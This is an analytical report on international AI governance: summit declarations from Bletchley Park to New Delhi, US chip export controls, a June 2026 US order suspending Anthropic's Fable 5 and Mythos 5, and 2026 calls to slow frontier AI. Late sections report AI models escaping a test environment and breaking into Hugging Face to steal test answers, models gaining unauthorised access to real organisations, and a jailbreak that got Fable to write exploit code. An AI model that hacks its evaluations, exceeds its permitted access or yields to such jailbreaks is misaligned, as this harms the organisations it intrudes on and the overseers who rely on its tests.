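South Korea and Britain co-hosted the second summit in May 2024, which produced the most specific warning of the four. The *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), published by Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, described two kinds of severe risk. A model might help non-state groups make chemical or biological weapons, or it might escape human oversight by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. The ministers planned to identify thresholds at which such risks would become severe, and hoped to have proposals before the next summit in France.

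Ministers from 27 countries signed the Seoul Ministerial Statement in May 2024, including those of India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria, the Philippines, Rwanda and Singapore. Brazil did not sign. China took part in the safety discussions but is not among the signatories listed in the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. Sixteen companies also promised to set risk thresholds beyond which they would not release a model.

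The Philippine minister, Ivan John Uy, said it was crucial to "prioritize safety, foster innovation, and ensure inclusivity", according to *DICT Philippines participates in AI Seoul Summit* (2024). Those were the summit's three official themes, so his remark shows that the Philippines was comfortable with all three, but it doesn't show which of them the country valued.

### Paris, 2025

France held the third meeting, the AI Action Summit, in February 2025, with India as co-chair. The summit's statement, as published by the office of the Prime Minister of Canada (2025), is mainly about access to AI, energy, jobs and the gap between rich and poor countries. Its signatories praised the work done at Bletchley Park and Seoul but left out the thresholds that ministers had planned at Seoul. The only risks they named as such were those "to information integrity".

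The first published list of signatories has 58 countries, the European Union and the African Union Commission. Brazil, India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda, Senegal, Singapore and South Africa signed, and so did China. The United States and Britain refused to sign.

The British government said it "agreed with much of the leader's declaration" but found it unclear on global governance and too weak on national security, according to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*. Five months later, a minister, Twycross (2025), gave the same reasons in a letter to a member of the House of Lords. The United States gave no official reason, and the Law Gazette wrote that the two countries had refused to sign "apparently for contrary reasons". ITPro's *UK and US reject Paris AI summit agreement* reported that Vice President JD Vance told the summit that too much regulation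 could hold the industry back.

Vance did warn the delegates that partnering with suppliers from authoritarian countries meant "chaining your nation to an authoritarian master", according to DW. A month earlier the Chinese company DeepSeek had released a cheap rival to American models, and Nvidia's shares had fallen 17%. Vance may well have believed his warning, but American companies stood to gain from it, so delegates from Kenya or Nigeria had good reason to discount it.

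### New Delhi, 2026

India hosted the AI Impact Summit in February 2026, the first in the series to be held in the global South. Around 100 people attended the Bletchley Park summit. Attendance estimates for New Delhi range from 300,000 to 600,000, but the event was partly a trade fair, and most of those people came as visitors.

The declaration, published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026), covers affordable access, skills, science, energy and economic growth. In its one passage on danger, governments recognised "the importance of security in AI systems" and of voluntary measures led by industry. It does not contain the words "safety", "risk" or "harm". Critics called the declaration too generic to protect the public, according to Khaleej Times' *Global summit calls for 'secure, trustworthy and robust AI'* (2026).

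The New Delhi Declaration had 88 endorsers when it came out on 21 February, according to Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026). Three days later it had 91, after Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala joined, according to IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026). The ministry's list now has 92: 90 countries, the European Union and a UN agricultural fund. The United States, Britain, China and Russia are on it.

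| On the published list | Bletchley Park, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 (ministers) | Paris, 2025 | New Delhi, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of countries | 28 | 27 | 58 | 90 |
| India, Indonesia, Kenya, Rwanda, Singapore | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Brazil | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Nigeria | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Philippines | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| South Africa | No | No | Yes | No |
| Bangladesh | No | No | No | Yes |
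| Pakistan | No | No | No | No |
| China | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| United States, Britain | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

Five former colonies signed every time. They endorsed both Britain's warning of catastrophe and India's text, which did not mention risk, and this suggests that they were not choosing very carefully between texts. Nigeria and South Africa, two of Africa's largest economies, signed in Paris but are missing from the Delhi list, although India was a more natural partner for them than France and was asking for even less. Pakistan's absence may be due to its rivalry with India, but that does not explain why Nigeria and South Africa are missing. Their absence may mean only that a ministry was slow to reply.

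### Safety inside the Delhi summit

Participants in New Delhi did discuss catastrophic risk. According to Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026), Yoshua Bengio presented the latest International AI Safety Report there, an international expert review that covers thresholds for dangerous capabilities. The governments therefore had access to the work that ministers had asked for at Seoul, but their declaration left it out.

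NeGD's *Global South Calls for Collective Action to Shape AI Safety and Standards*, a blog post on an Indian government site, describes the last in a series of sessions on international coordination on AI safety. Ministers, heads of international bodies and safety experts discussed how developing economies could shape standards together instead of remaining "rule-takers". The author starts from the premise that frontier AI is advancing faster than the institutions meant to govern it, and so accepts that there is a danger but objects to who writes the rules. The post does not report any agreement, and its author does not speak for the government.

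Thirteen AI companies, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and India's Sarvam AI, also signed commitments in New Delhi. They promised to publish anonymised findings on how people use their systems and to improve testing in neglected languages, according to Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2026) in *For People, Planet, and Progress*, an essay collection from the research centre Carnegie India. Better testing in Tamil or Swahili could make models safer, since safeguards built mainly in English can fail in other languages. But nothing in the Delhi commitments would stop a release, whereas the companies at Seoul had promised to say when they would withhold a model.

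India's own policy is more cautious than the declaration. Its information technology ministry published AI governance guidelines in November 2025, three months before the summit. They include "innovation over restraint" among seven principles and advise against a separate AI law for now. But they also include safety as a principle, give a national AI safety institute a role in carrying out the policy, and list loss of control over AI systems among the risks to manage.

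### Why the safety language thinned

Singh and colleagues count 15 references to AI safety in the Bletchley declaration, 14 in a declaration that leaders signed at Seoul, six in Paris and none in New Delhi. Over the same period, the summit moved from Britain to India and the number of countries listed more than tripled. These changes do not by themselves show that the South dropped a Western preoccupation once it hosted a summit.

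The sequence of summits does not support this. The largest change came between Seoul and Paris, when the passages on weapons and deception disappeared. France, which hosted the Paris summit, is a former imperial power. South Korea, a Japanese colony until 1945, co-hosted the summit that produced the most specific warning. India had signed the stronger texts at Bletchley Park and Seoul.

India may have begun with stronger wording than it ended with. Its working group for the summit was called "Safe and Trusted AI", but the heading in the declaration is "Secure and Trusted AI". The group proposed an AI Safety Commons, a shared store of tools for testing models in the global South, but governments recognised a "Trusted AI Commons" instead. Singh and colleagues write that India did not push to include the word "safety" in the declaration, which does not mean that India wanted to remove it.

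The passage on security hardly changed in the final days, though the text may have had to be vague to win so many signatures. A revised draft that the EU's member states received on 10 February, in the Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), already contained the passage almost word for word. The Oman Observer reported that India's government held back the declaration for a day to get as many signatures as possible. The extra day brought in more without weakening the passage.

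The drafters may have aimed for many endorsements from the start, but adding countries weakens a text only if one of them objects to stronger wording. It is hard to see why Bhutan or Paraguay would object to a sentence about engineered pathogens when the duties would fall on American and Chinese companies. Kenya and Singapore endorsed the Delhi text, and seven months later both accepted stronger language by signing the Finnish and Norwegian appeal for mandatory testing of the most capable models.

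The United States was the country most likely to object. President Trump's administration had refused to sign even the mild Paris statement, and Vance had mocked "hand-wringing about safety" in his speech there. In June 2025 the administration turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Britain had renamed its institute the AI Security Institute within days of the Paris summit. In December 2025 the international network of these institutes also dropped "safety" from its name, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

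In New Delhi, the head of the American delegation, Michael Kratsios, said, "We totally reject global governance of AI," according to Arab News' *Global AI summit in India still without final statement*. The same day, the United States and India issued a joint statement promising an approach "unapologetically friendly to entrepreneurship and innovation". The United States then endorsed the main declaration, in which nearly every initiative is voluntary or non-binding. Brookings takes this as a sign that Washington may accept voluntary cooperation while opposing formal rules. The endorsement also fits the idea that the text was written so that Washington could sign it, although no published draft shows an American official asking to remove the word "safety".

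American pressure can't explain how the change began, though. The Seoul ministers' statement of May 2024, issued eight months before Trump took office, already calls the next meeting the "AI Action Summit". France had changed the summit's focus by then, probably for its own reasons, since it has AI companies to promote and wanted investment. India wanted investment too, and companies announced more than $200 billion of it around the Delhi summit.

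The best explanation is therefore a combination of interests. France widened the agenda, the new American government made it harder for hosts that wanted its signature to include safety language, and India had other priorities and little reason to resist. Colonial history may have influenced India's choice of themes, such as affordable access to AI, but it does not explain why the warnings disappeared.

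### Who had a say

Critics often say the early summits treated the South as an audience. According to the United Nations, its Secretary-General, António Guterres, told the Paris summit that power over AI "sits in the hands of a few" and that most developing nations were "left out in the cold".

Brazil, India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria, the Philippines and Rwanda all signed the declaration at Bletchley Park, the first of the summits. Their signatures are good evidence against the claim that catastrophic risk is a purely Western concern. They are weaker evidence against the complaint that these countries lack influence, since a government can endorse a text it had little part in writing.

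Seoul provides the best evidence for that complaint. On the first day, leaders of ten countries and the EU signed the main declaration and an annex, the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), which prepared the way for a network of safety institutes. None of the ten countries was from Africa, South Asia or Latin America. India, Kenya and Nigeria signed only the ministers' statement the following day. However, the ten included Singapore, a former British colony that is rich and technically advanced. Wealth and technical capacity seem to have determined who was in the smaller group.

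Unlike earlier hosts, who had relied on invitations, India opened its summit to the public, but some people still complained of exclusion. According to *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit?* (Alanoca and Okolo, 2026), Alondra Nelson, who once led the White House science office, objected that the dates clashed with the Lunar New Year and the start of Ramadan. She also objected that civil society groups had no place in the main discussions on a day when the heads of large technology companies attended. The paper adds that groups working on AI ethics and safety increasingly meet at side events. This criticism of a southern government is much the same as the one southern governments had made of Britain.

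### The network of safety institutes

Joining the network takes more effort than signing a declaration, because members work together on how to test models. The network first met in San Francisco in November 2024. According to Kenya News Agency's *Ambassador Thigo Leads Kenya's Participation in Historic AI Safety Network Launch*, Kenya joined at the start as the only African member, represented by its special envoy for technology, Philip Thigo. Singapore, which had set up its own institute after the Bletchley Park summit, is also a member.

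The other members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, South Korea, Britain and the United States. When the network met in Seoul in the summer of 2026, it had the same ten members as at its launch, according to the British institute (AISI, 2026). India announced its own safety institute in January 2025 but is not a member. Neither are Brazil, Indonesia, Nigeria, the Philippines or Rwanda, although all five agreed at Bletchley Park to support an "internationally inclusive network" of research on frontier AI safety.

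Cost is probably part of the reason. Singh and colleagues note that evaluating AI models is expensive and that large technology companies and state-backed institutes do most of it. Kenya's membership lets it take part in discussions about how to test models, but does not give it the capacity to test them at home.

The network's members also have their own interests. Three days before the Delhi summit opened, NIST (2026), the American standards agency that houses CAISI, announced that the centre would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the network. Most governments do the same without announcing it, but an Indian or Nigerian official who already doubted that the network's tests would be neutral could take the statement as confirmation.

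In New Delhi, Kenya announced a partnership with India and Italy to spread voice-based AI services across Africa, according to its Ministry of ICT's *India, Italy, and Kenya Partner to Drive Sovereign AI Adoption Across Africa* (2026). The Kenyan government seems to see no contradiction between working with Washington on safety tests and with New Delhi on wider use of AI.

The next summit will take place in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, according to Swissinfo's *Swiss minister calls for 'genuinely multi-stakeholder' process in AI governance* (2026). Switzerland intends to make the participation of developing countries one of its main themes, according to La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026). Singh and colleagues suggest that the Swiss open talks on an institution that would audit AI models for the whole world, similar to CERN, the European physics laboratory near Geneva. It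 could give Nigeria or Bangladesh test results that did not come from an American company or the American government.

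## Export controls and the June 2026 cut-off of AI models

Unlike the summit declarations, American export controls are binding, and they apply to buyers all over the world, who have no vote on them. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the controls. It has applied them mainly to the chips that companies use to train AI models, but for 18 days in June 2026 the government also applied them to two AI models.

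### How the chip controls work

BIS starts from a chip's total processing performance (TPP), which is roughly the trillions of calculations it can do each second multiplied by the number of bits in each calculation. Nvidia's H100 does about 989 trillion 16-bit calculations a second, so its TPP is about 15,800. The strictest controls start at 4,800. A company shipping a chip above that level has to check where it is going, who owns the buyer and what the buyer will do with it, any of which can mean the company needs a licence.

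Ownership matters because a Chinese company can buy through an office in Malaysia. Since November 2023, sellers have needed a licence to sell to any buyer with its headquarters or parent company in China, wherever the buyer is, according to *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*, a client note from the law firm Greenberg Traurig.

BIS also claims authority over chips that foreign factories make with American software or equipment. An American official can therefore block a sale from a Taiwanese factory to a Malaysian data centre. Washington writes the chip list alone, whereas the seven governments that founded the missile regime had to agree on its list.

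### The reasons officials gave

BIS at first justified the controls by citing military rivalry with China. Its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) tightened the October 2022 rules to restrict China's access to "critical technologies to modernize its military capabilities". In 2024 BIS also justified the controls on the grounds that AI could help governments "monitor, track, and surveil citizens".

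The Biden administration widened the aim of export controls again in its last week. Its January 2025 rule sought to keep advanced AI from malicious actors while supplying buyers who accepted safety and security conditions, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. The rule put every country into one of three groups.

| Group | Countries | Access to advanced chips |
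|---|---|---|
| Top | 18 partners, including Britain, France, Japan, Ireland and South Korea | No national quota |
| Middle | Most of the world, including India, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Kenya, Nigeria, South Africa and Brazil, but also Poland, Portugal and Switzerland | A quota of about 50,000 H100s per country over three years, with separate allowances for approved companies |
| Bottom | Countries under American arms embargoes, including China, Russia, Iran, Sudan and the Democratic Republic of the Congo | Almost none |

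No country in Africa, Latin America or South Asia, including India, was in the top group. But the groups did not exactly match colonial history. Ireland and South Korea, both former colonies, were in the top group, while Portugal, which ruled Angola until 1975, was in the middle group with Angola. The groups did not match alliances either, since Poland and Portugal were in the middle group despite belonging to NATO. Washington seems to have ranked countries by how far it trusted them to keep chips away from China.

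The conditions on the middle group had a real safety purpose. A trained model is a file, so a thief who copies it from a poorly secured data centre has the whole model. According to BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, companies could earn their own allowances, outside the national quota, by meeting requirements on cybersecurity, staff and supply chains. France had no quota, although models could also be stolen from French data centres. Akin Gump's *BIS Issues New Framework for AI Diffusion* explains that the rule also restricted exports of the weights of the most advanced closed models but did not cover models whose weights were already public.

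The Trump administration dropped the AI Diffusion Rule two days before companies had to start complying. In BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), officials said it would have stifled American innovation and harmed relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status". The American government thus endorsed the complaint that the rule ranked nations. In the same announcement, officials promised technology for "trusted foreign countries" and said the remaining controls aimed to maintain "global AI dominance". Kharon, a sanctions and trade-controls research company, noted at the time that Nvidia had publicly opposed the rule.

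In December 2025 President Trump went further and agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip, which is more powerful than the H100, to customers in China. According to *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy* (2026), the chips would pass through the United States for laboratory tests and presumably face a 25 per cent tariff on the way. The rule in the Federal Register (2026) limits sales to China and Macau to half the volume that American customers buy, and forbids sellers to divert factory capacity from American orders. A tariff does not reduce any danger that advanced chips in Chinese hands may pose. Supporters could reply that selling older chips keeps Chinese companies dependent on American suppliers, which is a commercial and strategic argument that has little to do with pathogens or loss of control.

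By January 2026, official announcements had given military modernisation, surveillance, misuse and dominance as reasons for restricting much the same chips. The earlier reasons were not necessarily false, since a different president had taken office and a control can serve several purposes at once. But foreign officials can see only the announcements, not the motives behind them.

### Rented chips and Malaysia

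A Chinese company that could not import a chip could still rent one in another country over the internet. On 16 November 2026 BIS moved to close this gap with a rule that it said would stop companies from getting round existing limits "through remote computing arrangements involving data centers in third countries" (BIS 2026).

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that anyone supplying advanced chips needs a licence if they know that a data centre will provide more than 12 million TPP (total processing performance) to companies from China, Macau or any other country under an American arms embargo. That is about 760 H100s, a small data centre by current standards, and operators must add together the capacity of sites that work as one. Operators already serving such customers above the limit have 90 days to get a licence.

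The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department found a "higher-than-normal risk" that buyers there would pass chips on. Four of the five are former colonies. Thailand is not, which suggests that the list is based on the locations of data centres and smuggling routes. However, qualifying buyers with American parent companies do not need the new licence, so an American cloud company in the Malaysian state of Johor can import chips more easily than a Malaysian company there. The exemption has a security rationale, because American officials can punish an American parent more easily, but it also gives American companies an advantage over local ones.

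Washington had reasons to worry about Malaysia. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026) describes suspicions that Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that rents out computing power, diverted Nvidia chips to China. Megaspeed serves Chinese companies from data centres in Southeast Asia, including Malaysia. In May 2026 officials were also asking whether Chinese companies had bought top Nvidia chips through subsidiaries in countries like Malaysia (Quartz, 2026). Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, admitted on 1 December that the authorities lacked proper records of who was buying chips. He asked the Americans for the names (*Malaysia asks US for names of firms importing advanced Nvidia chips*, CNA, 2026).

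Johari had already told data centre operators to comply, two days after BIS announced the rule. Compliance could be expensive, since Malaysia has attracted nearly $100 billion of data centre investment since 2021, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). The prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, was more selective, telling parliament that Malaysia would accept an American condition that chips made there by American companies go only to the United States, but would not stop Chinese or other investors from making chips for their own markets. He compared this to a Saudi oil investor wanting the oil sent home for processing, and said "we have no other choice" if Malaysia wants to advance its electronics industry, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026).

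On 6 December Malaysian Prime Minister Anwar ordered two ministers to assess the effect of US chip export restrictions on tens of thousands of jobs (The Straits Times, *Malaysian PM Anwar wants ministers to assess impact of US chip restrictions*, 2026). He found the matter quite worrying but under control (Malaysiakini, *Johari, Amir to assess impact of US chip export restrictions*, 2026).

Malaysia's response is compliance at a cost, which is high on the ladder of uptake, even though Malaysia is a former British colony whose prime minister has often criticised the United States over Gaza. Anwar did not need to trust the messenger to comply, because he needed American investment. He stopped complying where it would have lost him Chinese investment as well. Hurd attributes this kind of obedience to self-interest, so Malaysia may well reconsider if Chinese chips become good enough.

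### The case for controlling chips

People who take catastrophic risk from AI seriously have good reasons to want chip controls, whatever Washington's motives. Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of chips, which officials can count, and one Taiwanese company makes nearly all the best ones. Copying a finished model costs almost nothing. Controlling chips is therefore the easiest way to limit how many organisations can build a dangerous model, and any future treaty on frontier AI would probably need a way to track them.

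The suspected leaks through Southeast Asia strengthen this case. Controls that only block chips from entering China achieve rather little while Chinese companies rent the same chips in Johor.

The main weakness of the chip rules is that they limit who can build frontier models but not how the permitted builders behave. American companies can buy as many chips as Nvidia will sell them, and no chip rule requires them to test a model before release. An Indonesian official could accept every argument for keeping chips scarce and still ask why the companies closest to building a dangerous model face no limit.

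### The order of 12 June

The United States briefly restricted an American company's finished models. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same model. It released Fable to the general public with strong safeguards, and gave Mythos, which had fewer, only to a small number of trusted partners, who used it to find and fix software weaknesses.

At 5.21 pm on Friday 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for "any foreign national, whether inside or outside the United States". The order also covered Anthropic's foreign staff. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government's letter cited national security but gave no details of the concern. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for all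 users.

Officials had learned that researchers at Amazon could bypass, or "jailbreak", Fable's safeguards. With the right prompts, Fable identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) disputes that this was dangerous, reporting that every model the company tested could write the same code, including its own older models and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Anthropic had a commercial interest in playing the flaw down, but if it was right, the order denied foreigners a capability they could already get from a Chinese company.

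Anthropic said officials should be able to block unsafe models through a legal process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", and that this order met none of those tests.

The models came back in stages:

- On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos to a set of American organisations. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, puts them at more than 100 companies and federal agencies.
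- On 30 June it lifted the controls on both models.
- On 1 July Fable returned to users worldwide. Anthropic was still discussing Mythos with the government on behalf of its other partners, including foreign ones.

In return Anthropic agreed to hunt for security problems, tell the government about malicious use of its models and contribute to standards for later ones, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. It also promised American officials early access to its most capable models for testing. It trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. The classifier blocks the technique that Amazon found more than 99 per cent of the time, but it also stops harmless requests more often.

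These promises were all to the American government. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said the work would "strengthen America's leadership in AI" (Enterprise AI World, *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*). He also warned in his letter that the controls could return if "circumstances change", according to Noqta (2026), a Tunisian technology site. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that the government also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners.

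There are at least three possible explanations for the order. Officials may have feared the jailbreak, and The Next Web mentions an unconfirmed report that they worried about a China-linked group using it. They may have wanted to keep the best models for Americans. Or they may have been punishing Anthropic, which had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. In February, President Trump had told federal agencies to stop using its models. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that some industry insiders favoured this third explanation. Dean Ball, a former adviser to the administration, couldn't tell whether the order was a legal vendetta or extreme hawkishness, and found it absurd that a government willing to sell advanced chips to China would ban Britons from using American models.

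If the order was part of a domestic quarrel, foreigners who read it as technology denial were wrong about the motive, though right about the effect. The reversal also counts against denial as a settled policy, because a government that wanted to keep Fable from Indians and Nigerians permanently would hardly have restored their access within three weeks without asking their governments for anything.

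### Passports and prompts

The danger officials described was misuse of the model. A criminal in Ohio could use the jailbreak as easily as one in Lagos, while a Nigerian nurse asking about drug doses threatened no one. Yet on its face, the order would have cut off the nurse and left the criminal in Ohio with access. The order also applied to British staff at the British government's AI Security Institute, which had helped test Fable's safeguards before the launch.

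The new classifier, by contrast, screens requests regardless of the user's nationality. It blocks the Ohioan and, apart from some false alarms, leaves the nurse alone. The government accepted it as part of the settlement. The safety problem was about how people used the models, and screening that use largely resolved it, so it is hard to say what the nationality rule had added besides time.

Officials may have chosen export controls for their speed. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls this the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model. Export law lets officials act within hours, but it restricts access by foreigners. It even treats letting a foreign colleague in California use a controlled technology as an export. Officials had no equally quick and obvious power to recall a model from Americans.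 On this account, they used the only tool readily available, and the distinction by nationality was incidental.

This defence holds up reasonably well for the first weekend but less well for the next two weeks, when the government had time to narrow the order to particular countries or kinds of request. Instead it first restored Mythos, the more dangerous version, to Americans. An official who already suspected that safety was a pretext would have found plenty of support in this sequence, even if each step had an innocent explanation.

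The order also left other countries unable to predict US export controls on AI models. The January 2025 rule on model weights was public and gave companies time to comply, but BIS formally repealed it in November 2026. Another letter could now arrive without warning, and neither a government nor a hospital in Abuja can plan around that.

### Who spoke of a kill switch

Public debate began at once in India, Anthropic's second-largest market. *Anthropic's model shutdown just handed India's sovereign AI movement its strongest argument* (Stan, 2026) reported two days after the order that some people were proposing a fund of 500 billion rupees (about $5 billion) a year for domestic AI. Others wanted India to embrace open-source and Chinese models, and start-ups were already turning towards self-reliance. The Indian government had adopted neither proposal.

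The government's response was much calmer. S. Krishnan, the senior civil servant in the information technology ministry, raised the "kill switch" with American officials in Washington. According to his account to Seth (2026) in *US assures India over AI ‘kill switch’ as ‘Pax Silica’ expands*, they told him that access to technology, "once it is provided, will not be cut off". Krishnan also interpreted the order charitably, saying the Americans were fundamentally worried about how people might use the models and were considering an internal review before release.

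Tom's Hardware's *US pulls the 'kill-switch' on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI models* collected responses from European and Canadian politicians, which can be compared with Krishnan's.

| Speaker | Position | Response |
|---|---|---|
| S. Krishnan | Senior civil servant, India | The Americans were concerned about use and had given an assurance |
| Mark Carney | Prime minister, Canada | "Nobody has done anything wrong", but Canada must diversify |
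| Emmanuel Macron | President, France | France and India should work together on AI |
| Al Carns | Member of Parliament and former minister, Britain | Britain needs its own advanced models |
| Christophe Grudler | Member of the European Parliament, France | The United States holds a "kill-switch" and is willing to use it |
| Bart Groothuis | Member of the European Parliament, the Netherlands | Europe needs its own models or faces "digital colonization" |

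Only one of the six spoke of colonisation, and that person comes from a country that once ruled Indonesia. The people in office used milder words than the legislators, whether their countries had been colonisers or colonies.

The June order is an unusually good test of how much colonial memory matters because it applied the same rule to every foreigner. Canadians and Indians lost access to the same model on the same evening, for the same stated reason. If a history of colonial rule were the main reason people took a security measure as an insult, Indians should have objected more sharply than the Dutch. On this evidence they did not, and three months later Macron and Pakistan's Dar complained about dependence in much the same terms.

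Six people are a small sample, and they are not perfectly comparable. Krishnan had just come from talks with the Americans and had good reason to be polite, and an Indian opposition politician might have sounded more like Groothuis. Many Europeans also had recent grievances against the Trump administration, including over tariffs, that could have the same effect as older ones. Colonial history could still influence how long people remember the cut-off. Indians who remember the cryogenic engines can connect it to an earlier case, while Canadians may see it more as an aberration.

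Elsewhere in the Global South the reaction was quieter, or at least got less attention. Noqta wrote that Fable's return was good news for developers in Tunisia, Saudi Arabia and the Gulf, but that their access now depended on continuing American approval. This was a commentator's judgement about business risk, not a claim about motives. A Tunisian developer who loses access to an American model has to find another foreign one, while a French developer can switch to a domestic one.

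### Domestic models, open weights and Pax Silica

The cut-off gave new arguments to people who already wanted domestic AI. Four months earlier, during the New Delhi summit, India had agreed with G42, a state-owned Emirati technology group, on a national supercomputer. Emirati money will pay for it and Indian rules will govern the data, but Joshi (2026) points out in *Early Lessons in the Pursuit of Sovereign AI* that its chips will be American. Joshi thinks complete independence is unrealistic for most countries and recommends that they spread their dependence among several partners. An Indian-owned machine would protect India from an order like that of 12 June, but not from new American restrictions on chips.

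Investors had recently valued Anthropic alone at $965 billion. A fund of $5 billion a year could pay for good models in Indian languages and for people who can run them, but it is unlikely to produce a rival to Fable.

Open-weight models are the cheaper protection against a cut-off. A company in Bengaluru that has downloaded a model can keep running it whatever Washington or Beijing decides. American customers reached the same conclusion. Companies rushed to sign backup contracts with foreign suppliers of open-weight models, according to the security executive Alex Stamos, cited by Tom's Hardware. China was offering such models, which made it an obvious source for Indian advocates of open-weight models.

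The order may have worked against its own purpose if it pushed customers from hosted American models to downloaded ones. Anthropic could fix the jailbreak for every user at once because it runs Fable on computers it controls. Nobody can do that for a model that thousands of people have copied, and anyone who has the weights can strip out the safeguards. The kind of safety measure that ended the dispute therefore cannot reach customers who switch. It is unclear how many have switched for good, since a customer can sign a backup contract without switching.

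The Indian government meanwhile moved closer to the United States. Krishnan was in Washington for a summit of Pax Silica, a growing American-led initiative to build AI supply chains without China, and India had sent a delegation less than two weeks after the cut-off. India had entered the missile regime in a similar way, seeking a place among the suppliers while complaining about what they did. Staying out of Pax Silica would not have protected India from American orders, since the June order applied to members and non-members alike, and membership at least gave it someone to ask for a guarantee.

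The guarantee is weak. Krishnan called it "an understanding" and said, "I think that was an assurance," which suggests that nobody had written it down. Less than a week later, Lutnick reserved the right to bring the controls back. A written promise with a notice period, or a commitment to base future restrictions on what users do rather than their nationality, would be far more valuable to India because the United States would face consequences for breaking it.

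## The 2026 calls to slow frontier AI and who answered them

Four weeks after Fable returned to users outside the United States, staff at frontier AI companies publicly asked for a way to slow development. By December, company heads, the leaders of Finland and Norway, the French president and the British prime minister had made overlapping requests, and some former colonies had responded. These requests are the closest AI diplomacy has come to an experiment on whether the messenger matters, although each messenger also changed the text.

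### The companies' warnings

The first request, a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", came out on 28 July 2026. More than 1,200 employees of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta signed it, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta (Nolan, 2026). Their main worry was that AI systems would start designing their own successors faster than anyone could understand or control. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools that a deliberate slowdown would need, but did not ask any company to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, said they wanted the option of a pause but not a pause itself.

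OpenAI had just disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to the test they were taking. Hugging Face had detected the intrusion, contained it and reported it to the police before OpenAI connected it to its own testing. That order of events should matter to a sceptical foreign ministry, which can discount a warning from OpenAI as coming from an interested party but doesn't need to trust OpenAI to believe in a break-in that the victim noticed first.

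Tyler Johnston, who runs a group that monitors the industry, found it striking that staff of bitter rivals agreed. Their agreement should impress Americans more than Indians or Nigerians, because all the companies could gain from a slowdown that stopped a newcomer in Bengaluru from catching up. In the worked example of a listener weighing warnings, a second speaker added almost nothing if the listener thought both had the same motive. The staff also addressed Washington, and some experts suggested that the eventual deal should resemble nuclear arms control, with the rivals checking one another, a kind of arrangement India has heard of before.

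In September Amodei went further and called for slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work could catch up. *BRICS missed the AI labs slow down warning. India should not* (MK, 2026), an opinion article in the Indian newspaper The Pioneer, reports that Altman, Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis backed him. Anthropic had also reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found three cases in which its models gained unauthorised access to real organisations. Admitting this probably hurt Anthropic's business more than another warning would have, because customers dislike suppliers whose products cause security breaches. A cynic could argue that the admission also advertised the models' capabilities.

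The columnist, Mithun MK, took the warnings more seriously because they came from "the people running the race" and not only from activists. He distrusted predictions of human extinction but thought that repeated failures were reason enough to act. He wanted India to propose a temporary pause that outsiders could verify, with independent evaluators inside the companies and agreed thresholds for extra testing or a halt. He also wrote that American and Chinese companies must not use a pause to preserve their lead, so India should combine restraint with wider access and public computing power. He was not speaking for his government, and complained that it had never publicly argued for any slowdown. His article shows that an Indian can believe the companies about the danger and still expect unfair terms.

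### Anthropic delays a model

On 30 November, Amodei announced a unilateral step in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Anthropic would postpone the pretraining of its next model (the long first stage of training) by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. It also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. As an experiment, it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for AI capabilities research. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay.

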